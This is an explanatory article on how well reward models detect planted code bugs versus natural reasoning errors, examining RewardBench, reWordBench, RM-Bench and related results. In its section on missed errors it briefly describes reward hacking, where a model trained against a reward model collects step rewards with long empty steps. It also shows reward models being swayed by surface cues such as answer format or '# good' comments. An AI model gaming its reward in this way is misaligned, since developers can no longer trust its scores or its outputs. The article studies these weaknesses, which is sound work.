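# How well reward models detect code and reasoning errors: constructed test pairs compared with real reasoning

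## Reward models and the two kinds of error they are tested on

A reward model is a machine-learning model, usually a slightly modified language model, that scores a proposed answer to a question. Developers use the scores to choose among several answers from a language model, or to train a language model to write answers that score higher. Some tasks don't need a reward model, because a short script can compare a computed number with the known result, or unit tests can run a program on inputs with known outputs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that these checks don't cover questions without a reference answer or the intermediate steps of a long solution.

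From about 2022, developers trained chatbots with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They had people compare pairs of chatbot replies, trained a reward model to predict which reply people would prefer, and then trained the chatbot on the reward model's scores. Developers later adapted this method to mathematics and code, where an answer can be right or wrong regardless of what people prefer.

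### Training on preference pairs

Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and attach a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. To fit that number to the pairs they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every item *i* a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ lets the score *r* take any value, positive or negative, which suits the output of a neural network. For a chosen answer with score $r_c$ and a rejected answer with score $r_r$ the formula becomes

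$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the network so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. In practice this means making the following loss small on average over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The chosen answer gives 55 and the rejected answer gives 45. If the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.18, the loss rises to 1.70, and the next training update pushes strongly toward reversing their order. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference. A score of 2.0 therefore ranks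 an answer only against other answers to the same prompt and has no fixed meaning such as "probably correct".

The formula also contains no term for errors. The loss falls whenever the chosen answer gets the higher score, whether the network has responded to a correct calculation, a neater layout or greater length. The features it learns to rely on depend on the training pairs.

### Outcome models, process models and judges

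An outcome reward model takes a problem and a whole solution and returns one score. Researchers can train it on preference pairs, or on individual solutions labeled right or wrong, in which case it learns to predict the label. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used the second method in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, checked the final answers automatically, and used the model's prediction at the last token (a word or piece of a word) as the solution's score. Lambert keeps the name "outcome reward model" for models trained on right-or-wrong labels, while Liu and colleagues also apply it to those trained on pairs. Lightman's team acknowledged that labeling solutions by their final answers marks a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

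A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, given the problem and all the steps up to and including that one. The score is typically the probability that the step is correct. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to get one score per solution. For example, four steps with probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.97 give a score of 0.27. The low third probability also shows where the mistake probably is, which an outcome model's single score cannot do.

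Process reward models (PRMs) differ in what they predict. Some learn from labels for whether a step is correct, the best known being the human labels in PRM800K, a dataset released by Lightman's team. Others learn to estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right final answer from that step onward. The two measures can differ because, as Liu and colleagues note, a logically correct step need not raise the chance of success, and a solver can sometimes recover from a wrong one.

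A generative judge is a language model that writes out its verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a judge that receives a question with two answers, writes a critique, and then chooses one of the answers. Other judges rate a single answer, and in some systems the score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes" after writing its analysis. Writing takes more computation than producing one number, but it lets the model work through the problem over many steps before reaching a verdict, while an ordinary scoring model has to do so in a single pass.

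A reward model can write out its judgments and also judge step by step. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains three generative models. The first answers yes or no to whether the final answer is correct. The second labels each step "correct" or "incorrect" and then gives an overall verdict. The third writes a rationale before each step verdict.

### What a missed error costs

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which means sampling N answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues had a model derived from GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems, and their best process reward model (PRM) selected a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. Because best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring answer, rare scoring mistakes can matter a great deal. If a reward model places one wrong solution in a hundred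 above every right one, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that such a solution wins is about 4% when the sample contains four wrong solutions and 63% when it contains a hundred. A reward model that looks accurate on single pairs can therefore still be a poor selector. This did not happen to Lightman's PRM on anything like that scale, since its lead over majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, grew with N.

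Training against a reward model carries a further risk. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert writes the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. If the reward model overlooks a certain kind of error, answers with that error keep their high scores and training has no reason to remove them. It may even make them more common. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns of one version of this, in which a model collects step rewards by writing long and empty intermediate steps. Lightman and colleagues put the general point briefly: a system built this way is "only as reliable as the reward model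 itself".

### Constructed and natural errors

Tests of reward models need wrong answers, and the wrong answers come from two places.

A constructed error is a mistake that a person, a program or a model has deliberately put into a correct solution. *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used collection of them. One member of the team took HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and added a bug by hand to the solution of each problem in six programming languages. The buggy programs still run, but each fails at least one unit test. For example, one function should return "true" if a list of deposits and withdrawals ever takes an account balance below zero. The correct version tests whether `balance < 0`, and the buggy version tests whether `balance == 0`. Given the transactions 1, 2, −4 and 5, the balance goes through 1, 3, −1 and 4. The correct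 function returns "true" at the third transaction, but the buggy one returns "false" because no transaction leaves the balance at exactly zero. The two programs are a minimal pair, meaning a correct and an incorrect solution that are identical except for the error.

A natural error is a mistake that a model made while trying to solve a problem. Lightman and colleagues printed several that their PRM missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The model correctly counted 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes, but it counted only five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour, and so answered 5/30 = 1/6. If Alice moves a green ball, for example, Bob's bag then holds two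 green balls and he can return either one, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

The altered line in the bank function plainly conflicts with the words "below zero" in the task description, so a checker can find the mistake by comparing the two. The sentence about the five colours is consistent with the text around it, and all the later lines follow from it, so a checker has to redo the count, or at least think to ask how many green balls Bob is holding.

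Natural errors can be easy to find. In the same set of examples, a solution divides 91 by 3 and gets 31, and the PRM flagged that mistake. Constructed errors can also be disguised. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a set of deliberately spoiled proofs in a language that a computer can check, includes wrong proofs with plausible English comments that appear to justify each step. The constructed/natural distinction concerns only where an error came from, but many tests also change how visible the error is and how hard the surrounding problem is.

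Some evidence suggests that an error's origin matters by itself. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports training language models on worked reasoning with artificial errors and corrections added. The models learned to repair the inserted errors but did not reliably repair their own, even though the artificial errors covered the overall range of the real ones. The result is only a hint about reward models, because the tasks were toy problems and the models were correcting reasoning instead of scoring it.

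### The claim, and what else could explain it

The claim at issue is that reward models reliably flag known bugs but do much worse on hard natural reasoning. The first part comes from *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test collection RewardBench. The best model scored 97% on its reasoning pairs, which are largely code with one or two tokens changed. The second part comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models could find the earliest mistake in solutions that language models had written to mathematics problems, many of them at Olympiad level. Existing process reward models (PRMs) typically failed to generalize to the harder problems. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures of success, so comparing their results shows a gap but not its cause.

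One possible explanation for the gap is a real weakness in reward models. They may recognise a line that looks wrong but be unable to follow an argument closely enough to see that it fails. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that generative reward models judge mathematics and code about as well as the underlying language model can reason. If this weakness is the main cause, the gap should remain when planted and natural errors come from equally hard problems and are scored by the same rule.

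The high scores on known bugs could instead come partly from surface cues. When a person wrote the chosen answer and a model wrote the rejected one, style alone may distinguish them, so a reward model can score perfectly without checking either answer for errors. Minimal pairs largely prevent this because the two texts share nearly every word, though an odd-looking token might still reveal the bug.

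Scoring format could also account for much of the difference in scores. Guessing gets 50% on a pair. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a newer test, requires the reward model to rank one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. If a model must name the first wrong step in a nine-step solution or declare the solution sound, it has ten possible replies. Models of equal ability would get quite different percentages under these three formats.

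The tests also differ in problem difficulty. The correct Python solutions in Muennighoff's collection average 181 characters, or a few short lines, while Zheng and colleagues report that annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics hesitated over some Olympiad-level solutions until they received reference answers. A bug planted in an Olympiad proof might be just as hard to catch as a mistake the solver made on its own.

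Solutions to hard problems are also more likely to be mislabeled. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, largely because too few annotators agreed on the first error. Datasets labeled only by final answer have no comparable filter. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 90%, and the remaining 10% looks like a failure to detect errors.

Lastly, the models may be out of date, since both results behind the claim are from 2024. Even then, Zheng's team found that general language models prompted to criticise solutions did better than the specialised PRMs, and that o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did better than the best open-weight critic they tested. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since, which may have closed some or all of the gap.

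## Planted bugs and reference solutions: the RewardBench pairs

The 97% in the first half of the claim is a score on the Reasoning section of RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues assembled from 1,431 pairs. In 984 of them, the rejected answer is a program with a planted bug. In the other 447, it is a language model's wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The section therefore contains both constructed and natural errors, judged by the same reward models and scored by the same rule. Lambert and colleagues also report separate results for the two groups in one table, which allows a closer comparison than two unrelated studies would, although the groups differ in more than the origin of their errors.

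The 81 models in the table reach their verdicts in different ways. Ordinary reward models score each answer separately, while the generative judges see both answers and can compare them line by line. Many of the others are chat models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For these, Lambert and colleagues computed an implicit score:

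$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability from the model before DPO training, and β is a constant. An answer scores high if training made it more likely. The full formula has another term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

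### The code pairs

The code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, as Muennighoff and colleagues named their collection of hand-planted bugs. Its 164 problems, each in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust, make 984 pairs, with the correct program as the chosen answer. The team sorted the bugs by type:

| Type of bug | What is wrong | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Missing logic | Necessary code is absent | 33 |
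| Excess logic | Extra code causes a mistake | 31 |
| Value misuse | A wrong value, such as 0 instead of 1 | 44 |
| Operator misuse | A wrong operator, such as `==` instead of `<` | 25 |
| Variable misuse | A wrong variable | 23 |
| Function misuse | A call to the wrong function | 8 |

The first problem in the collection has a bug of the missing-logic type. The task is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The correct Python function computes the distance between each pair as `abs(elem - elem2)` and returns "true" as soon as it finds a distance below the threshold. The buggy version differs only in computing the distance as `elem - elem2`, without the absolute value. Given the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and a threshold of 0.5, the correct function returns "false", because the closest numbers are 1.0 apart. The buggy function starts with 1.0 − 2.0 =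 −1.0, which is less than 0.5, and returns "true". The task description includes this list and the right answer as an example, so a careful reader can catch the bug by working through one case.

Muennighoff's team left such worked examples out of the Rust descriptions. Among RewardBench's programming languages, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and several of the best reward models scored lowest on Rust. The missing examples may partly explain this, but Rust is also rarer than Python or Java in the code used to train models.

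Picking the better of two programs is much easier than repairing one. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same buggy programs along with their unit tests and asked for corrected versions, and it fixed 47.8% of them. One buggy function returned the cube of a number where the tests expected the square, and GPT-4 replied that the function seemed to be working fine. When the team supplied the task description instead of the tests, the rate rose to 80.7%, partly because a model can then write the function from scratch without finding the bug. The GPT-4 versions on RewardBench, which were newer but were also shown the correct program, chose it in well over 90% of the pairs.

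The 984 pairs also provide less evidence than 984 independent pairs would. Muennighoff's team made the bugs as similar as possible across the six languages, so a model that detects a bug in Java will usually detect it in Go. The effective sample for judging how many different errors a model can detect is therefore closer to 164.

### The mathematics pairs

For the other 447 pairs, Lambert and colleagues took problems from MATH, a public collection of competition problems with human-written solutions. The chosen answer is the human reference solution. The rejected answer comes from the test portion of PRM800K, a dataset of solutions written by a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. Lambert's team kept only GPT-4 solutions that contained an error.

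RewardBench doesn't use PRM800K's step labels to score these pairs, so a reward model can rank a pair correctly without identifying which step is wrong, or even detecting that any particular step is wrong.

The two solutions in each of these pairs have different authors and may differ in method, layout, length and amount of explanation. They are therefore not minimal pairs, and a reward model could identify the correct solution from style alone.

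Mathematics and code count equally in the combined Reasoning score, although there are more than twice as many code pairs, because Lambert and colleagues gave each mathematics pair extra weight. For example, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo averaged 98.1% over the six programming languages and 67.3% on mathematics, for a combined score of 82.7%. It would have scored 88.5% if every pair had counted the same. So although most of the section's pairs are code with small changes, the mathematics pairs carry half of the weight in the well-known 97% score.

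### What the 2024 table contains

The results below are a selection from the table Lambert and colleagues printed, with models up to May 2024. The code column gives the lowest and highest scores among the six languages.

| Model | How it reaches a verdict | Mathematics pairs (%) | Code pairs (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | judge | 67.3 | 96.0–99.4 | 82.7 |
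| GPT-4o | judge | 72.5 | 93.9–98.2 | 84.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | judge | 61.1 | 94.5–98.2 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | judge | 88.5 | 93.3–97.6 | 92.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | judge | 40.6 | 72.3–83.2 | 59.1 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) | reward model | 98.7 | 92.1–98.2 | 97.3 |
| OpenAssistant (1.4 billion) | reward model | 95.1 | 48.8–68.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen1.5-Chat (0.5 billion) | DPO score | 70.7 | 46.3–53.0 | 59.8 |
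| Beaver reward model (7 billion) | reward model | 8.7 | 54.3–67.1 | 34.6 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | reward model | 4.3 | 0.6–100.0 | 34.0 |

The first three rows fit the claim very well. GPT-4 Turbo missed only one of the 164 planted bugs in Python, yet it preferred the wrong mathematics solution almost a third of the time. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o showed the same pattern. These three judges alone would suggest that planted bugs are much easier to detect than a model's own mistakes.

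Lambert and colleagues also wrote that some subsets, mostly in the Reasoning section and a section of trick questions called Chat Hard, had "low ceilings on performance", meaning that even the best models they tested scored well below 100%. They thought better training data and methods could raise scores on these subsets, so "ceiling" here refers to the best result so far rather than a limit on what reward models can do.

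The description fits the Chat Hard scores in the printed table much better than the Reasoning scores. On one Chat Hard subset, where the rejected answer responds to a slightly different question, the best score is 83.6%. On the Reasoning pairs, the best score is 98.7% for mathematics and at least 96.6% for every programming language. The paper's plot of the score distribution covers only the first 42 models collected, so the remark about Reasoning may predate the strongest reward models.

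The errors in these pairs are natural, but ArmoRM still scored 98.7%, making about six mistakes on 447 pairs, while GPT-4 Turbo made about 146. ArmoRM was a fairly small model, and the results of even smaller ones suggest that its lead came from something other than much greater skill at checking competition mathematics.

### Scores far from chance in both directions

The 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model scored 95.1% on mathematics, higher than any of the large judges. On code, where the two answers are nearly identical, it averaged 60%. If it could find the flaws in 95% of wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems, it should also detect errors in ten-line programs fairly often. A larger OpenAssistant model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored higher on code (72%) but much lower on mathematics (44.7%).

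A series of models from the company Contextual AI makes the same point more cleanly. The company applied one training method, called KTO, to four sizes of an open model family named Pythia. On code all four were close to guessing, with averages between 44% and 52%. On mathematics they scored as follows:

| Size of the Pythia model | Mathematics pairs (%) | Average over code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 77.6 | 51.3 |
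| 2.8 billion | 75.8 | 48.5 |
| 6.9 billion | 57.5 | 50.8 |
| 12 billion | 38.0 | 44.5 |

The smallest of these models beat GPT-4 Turbo on the mathematics pairs, and the largest did worse than chance. The models were probably responding to some feature of the solutions other than the errors, and that response changed with model size. It is hard to believe that larger models were steadily worse at detecting mathematical errors.

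The lowest scores are the most informative. On 447 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 45% and 55% nineteen times out of twenty. The Beaver reward model scored 8.7%, so it separated human solutions from model solutions very reliably but ranked them in the wrong order. Multiplying all its scores by −1 would raise its accuracy to 91.3% (assuming no ties), above Gemini 1.5 Pro's, without improving its mathematical ability.

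For scores this extreme to be possible, something must distinguish the two sides of nearly all the mathematics pairs. It is unlikely to be mathematical correctness, since developers don't train reward models to prefer wrong answers. A surface difference between human and model solutions would explain both extremes. If the human solutions are consistently shorter, then even without evaluating the argument, a reward model that favors short solutions will score far above 50% and one that favors long explanations will score far below it.

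Length is a plausible part of that difference. Because reward models often favour longer answers, Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that chosen answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. This stops a model from winning by preferring length, but a model with that preference can score below chance. Lambert and colleagues acknowledged that the format of the reasoning pairs might contain spurious correlations, a problem that a later test, RewardMATH, was designed to fix. They did not measure how much of each model's mathematics score came from these correlations.

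The code pairs show almost none of this pattern. Fourteen of the 81 models scored below 40% on mathematics. On code, no model except the DeBERTa model scored below 38% in any language, and most weak models scored near 50%. One would expect this from minimal pairs, because a reward model that can't find the bug has few other differences to judge by and so chooses correctly about half the time.

The DeBERTa model preferred the correct program in all 164 Python pairs but in only one of the 164 C++ pairs, even though the bugs are essentially the same. An ability to understand bugs would not explain that difference. Perhaps the correct and buggy files in some languages differ in a small formatting detail, or something went wrong when the team ran this model. It also got exactly 0% on two of the Chat Hard subsets and 100% on another, which makes a technical fault more plausible. The argument about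 surface differences doesn't depend on this model, because the Beaver model and another reward model at 10.7% have unremarkable code scores.

### What this does to the judges' results

The same surface difference could also have lowered the scores of the large judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 72% and 83% on code but 40.6% on mathematics, which is too low for plain guessing. It apparently somewhat preferred the model's solution to the human one. A judge that favors full explanations might do this when it can't identify the right answer.

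A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Imagine a judge that correctly checks the mathematics in a share *d* of the pairs and goes by style in the rest, where it prefers the model's solution with probability *q*. Its pair accuracy is

$$A = d + (1-d)(1-q).$$

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 0.673. If style had no effect on its choices (*q* = 0.5), *d* would be 0.35. If it nearly always preferred the model's style when in doubt (*q* = 0.9), *d* would be 0.64. The same score could therefore come from a judge that detects about a third of the errors or one that detects almost two thirds. Real judges don't divide pairs so neatly, but the mathematics scores clearly don't directly measure error detection.

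Part of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's results on code and on mathematics may still reflect a real weakness. Even with *q* = 0.9, its implied detection rate on mathematics is far below its accuracy on code. But the mathematics problems were also harder than the programs, and we can't use the table to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of where the errors came from.

The Reasoning score hides these differences because it averages the code and mathematics results. Claude 3 Opus was excellent on code and mediocre on mathematics, and scored 78.7%. The 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model scored 77.5%, although it was poor on code, because it was excellent on mathematics. A developer who saw only these two scores would think the models were about equally good at the same task.

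### Memorised solutions

Memorization could also explain high mathematics scores. The MATH solutions have been public since 2021, so language models may have been trained on them. A reward model built from such a language model might correctly score the reference solution above the wrong one because the reference text is more familiar from training, without checking either solution for errors.

Lambert and colleagues did not test this idea. They mentioned contamination, the presence of test data in a model's training data, only as a risk for two of the chat datasets. The scores don't settle the question either. Memory could help explain why some small models did so well on mathematics, but not the scores below 10%, since familiarity should raise a score. The style explanation covers both cases, so it needs fewer assumptions, but memory could still have helped some models.

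The DPO score compares the probability a model gives an answer before and after training. In an experiment designed for another purpose, Lambert's team used only the probability after training. For fourteen chat models, accuracy on the Safety section fell by 10 to 49 points. On the Reasoning section, no model lost more than 1.6 points and eleven improved, one by 13.7 points.

The probability a model gives to a text therefore identifies the better answer in these pairs about as well, on its own, as what the model learned from preferences. Memorised solutions would have this effect, because a model gives high probability to text it has seen before. Planted bugs would too, because a bug is often an unexpected word in an otherwise ordinary program, which lowers the probability of the text even if the model has never seen the original. The measure also favours short answers, as the paper points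 out, because every additional word lowers the total probability. The paper reports the change only for code and mathematics combined, so we can't tell which of the three effects was at work.

A direct test would need new problems whose solutions nobody had published before the models' training ended. If people wrote those solutions in the same style as the MATH references, a drop in accuracy would suggest that the models had relied on memory. If accuracy stayed the same, the models would more likely be responding to style or actually checking the solutions. Rewriting the human solutions in the language model's style would help distinguish between those two explanations.

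Memorization is a possible concern for the code pairs too, because the correct programs are the published HumanEval solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues noted that many developers already remove HumanEval from their training data, but warned that this may not be true for all models, for example GPT-4. The buggy versions were new in 2023, but a model that had memorized the original program could detect the changed word without working out what the program does.

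### How quickly the section filled up

RewardBench was released in March 2024. Its main developer, the nonprofit research institute Ai2, listed the five best models overall at the time in its announcement (Ai2's *RewardBench*). In the paper's later table, those five score from 58.0% to 88.5% on Reasoning. ArmoRM scores 97.3% and a second reward model 94.7% in the same table, whose newest entries are from May 2024. The best Reasoning scores were therefore close to 100% within a few months of the benchmark's release.

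At that level, the remaining differences between scores mean little. ArmoRM's 98.7% on mathematics means it got about six pairs wrong, and wrong labels or odd solutions could explain all of them. By June 2025, Malik and colleagues had replaced the benchmark with RewardBench 2, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. A higher score on the original also no longer reliably indicated a more useful reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to do worse when used to train a chatbot.

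The detailed results by programming language and for mathematics therefore cover models from the first half of 2024, and they don't show how well the models of 2026 detect errors. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of written instructions for generative judges, reports RewardBench's Reasoning section as a single column, which combines the minimal code pairs with the comparison between human and model solutions.

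## Changing the wording but not the correctness

In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box, using the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, and the wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer", so the format alone identifies the correct solution. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats and left the rest of each solution unchanged. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 ranked 95% of the pairs correctly before the swap and 73% after it.

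In 2024, one reward model got 98.7% of these pairs right and another got 8.7%. The box may well be part of the surface difference behind these extreme scores. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) accepts the finding and adds that the layout favors reward models trained on GPT-4 preference data.

Wu's team tested seven ordinary reward models and three generative judges, all leaders of the RewardBench ranking in December 2024. The swap lowered the scores of nine models by 2 to 23 percentage points and barely changed the tenth's. One of the nine scored only 55% before the swap, which is strangely low for a RewardBench leader and may mean that the team's run went wrong. Skywork's model fell from 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on the format would have fallen to 5%, so Skywork's was using other information too, but at least a fifth of its rankings depended on the format. The 73% may also reflect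 more than error detection, because people still wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones.

These results suggest that a reward model can learn what correct solutions usually look like without learning to check them. *RRM* (2024) gives a simple example, in which a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens if 80% of the winning answers are longer. Recognizing how correct solutions usually look would be enough to pass a test where the wrong answers look different, and planting an error can alone make an answer look different.

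The swap is one of 28 changes in reWordBench. Some had little effect. For example, adding ten quotation marks to each side of the prompt and the answer moved no model's accuracy by more than 4 points. Machine paraphrasing, which the team lists only for pairs outside mathematics and code, lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 91% to 75%. The team checked only a small number of the paraphrases by hand, so part of that drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

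### Code pairs with identical style

Wu's ten models had a median score of 96% on RewardBench's Python pairs. These are minimal pairs, so a model that judged by general appearance should score about 50%. The mechanism, taken literally, therefore does not hold for code. The models were clearly responding to the bug, either because they could work out what the program does or because the changed token looked out of place.

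Four of the changes in reWordBench help to separate these possibilities. Each alters both programs in a pair without affecting what either one computes.

| Change to the Python pairs | Lowest accuracy (%) | Median (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 96 | 99 |
| Rename variables and remove unneeded spaces | 62 | 88.5 | 96 |
| Add the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs | 60 | 92 | 99 |
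| Add "# bad" to the correct program and "# good" to the buggy one | 10 | 27 | 63 |
| Append the other program after the end of each | 13 | 48 | 81 |

Renaming the variables makes a memorized solution much harder to recognize, yet the median fell by less than 8 points, so familiar layout and word-for-word memory of the published programs explain only a small part of the high scores. But the bug can still look out of place after renaming. For example, the faulty test in the bank-account function conflicts with the task description whatever the variable is called.

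The comments had a much larger effect when they differed between the programs. Most of the models ranked the pair correctly when both programs carried the comment "# bad", but incorrectly when the buggy program carried "# good". These models could pick the right program from the code, but the differing comments had more influence on the ranking. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports a similar bias in language models acting as judges. Comments declaring the code correct and longer variable names both raised the judges' ratings, even though neither changed what the code did.

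The results for the last change in the table are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the models really check the code. Wu's team appended the other program in the pair to each program, so both texts contain the same two programs in opposite order. Each program ends with a return statement, so a checker has to know that only the first one runs. Three reward models scored 21% or less, which means they consistently favored the text whose correct program never runs. A judge with 70 billion parameters scored highest, at 81%. Most of the models could apparently recognize a mistaken line but not reliably work out whether it would run.

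### Natural errors in plain and elaborate style

A reward model can rank a correct answer above a wrong one even when the error barely changes the score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored three one-sentence accounts of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong, scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. The error lowered the score by 0.01, while a few extra words raised it by 0.19.

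RM-Bench tests this systematically. Its mathematics and code errors are mistakes a model made while solving problems, although its chat errors were inserted deliberately. Liu's team had GPT-4o answer each problem several times, checked the results against reference answers or unit tests, and kept one right and one wrong answer. The problems come from MATH and HumanEvalPack, which RewardBench also uses, but here GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to get a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type.

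Three reward models appear in both Wu's and Liu's results. The table shows their accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and on RM-Bench when both answers have the same style.

| Reward model | Planted Python bugs, RewardBench (%) | GPT-4o's code errors, RM-Bench (%) | Mathematics, RewardBench (%) | Mathematics, RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3 (8 billion parameters) | 96 | 52 | 91 | 62 |
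| URM-LLaMa-3.1 (8 billion) | 86 | 56 | 98 | 64 |
| InternLM2 (20 billion) | 96 | 57 | 94 | 68 |

The three models lose 30 to 44 points on code. RM-Bench has only 228 code problems, so guessing could score about 43% to 57%. None of the three scored clearly above that range.

One of the code problems shows what they were missing. The task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. GPT-4o's wrong answer calls Python's built-in `round` function and includes an explanation that it rounds halves away from zero. But `round` actually rounds halves to the nearest even number, so it returns 14. Nothing in the answer conflicts with the task description, so a checker has to know how `round` behaves or try an example.

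The two tests differ in more than the origin of their errors. Liu's team could keep only the 228 of 984 problems for which GPT-4o produced both a right and a wrong program, so the easiest ones dropped out. The RM-Bench problems also cover six programming languages, while Wu's figures are for Python alone. Two separately written answers differ in many ways that don't affect correctness, any of which can change the score more than the error does. The table is good evidence that success on planted bugs doesn't carry over to a model's own bugs in similar tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from harder problems and how much from the loss of the minimal-pair format.

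Liu's team also compared answers in different styles. On mathematics, the original Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an older version of the model that Wu's team tested, scored 88% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, 66% when the styles matched and 28% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. A model that judged by style alone would score 100%, 50% and 0%. Style made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, which scored 75%, 72% and 67%. Its 72% was the best same-style result on mathematics among the nearly 40 models. The best same-style result on code was 61%, from a model with 340 billion parameters. A preference for elaborate answers explains why the older Skywork model fell from 66% to 28%, but not why it scored only 66% when the styles matched.

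### Removing or altering the question

Whether a solution is correct depends on the question, so a reward model that can't see the question should do much worse. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this with best-of-N in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. A small language model wrote eight solutions to each problem in four mathematics collections, and a reward model chose one. The researchers tested an outcome reward model and a process reward model (PRM), each with 8 billion parameters, and removed or replaced parts of the models' input.

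| What the reward model received | Problems solved, outcome model (%) | Problems solved, PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question, first half of the steps missing | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question, second half of the steps missing | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Solution with a different question | 24.0 | 23.2 |

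Both reward models kept roughly three quarters of their benefit when the question was removed, but none when they were given the wrong question. Xu's team found a similar pattern in the scores of a smaller PRM. Removing the question changed the scores less than replacing it did, and on grade-school word problems, altering the numbers in the question changed them most.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is consistent and don't understand the problem. Their results fit the claim about consistency well, but the claim about understanding is stronger than the experiment supports, because a solution often repeats most of the question. If a solution begins "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back", a reader can reconstruct much of the problem, and can check that 3 + 3 = 6 without seeing it. Also, a solution is wrong if the numbers in the question have changed,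 so a careful checker should lower its score too.

The results for half-solutions raise more doubt about the reward models. The outcome model could still pick out good solutions when it saw only the first half of the steps and no final answer. Early mistakes could explain some of this, but the solver was a weak model with 1 billion parameters, and its bad attempts may have looked worse from the start. With a much stronger solver, full information improved the results by only 2 or 3 points, so that version of the test provides little evidence either way.

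A model that checks for consistency will catch many errors, including most arithmetic slips. But it will tend to miss a misreading of the problem if the rest of the solution is consistent with it, as with the count of five ways to exchange balls of the same color in the puzzle about Alice and Bob.

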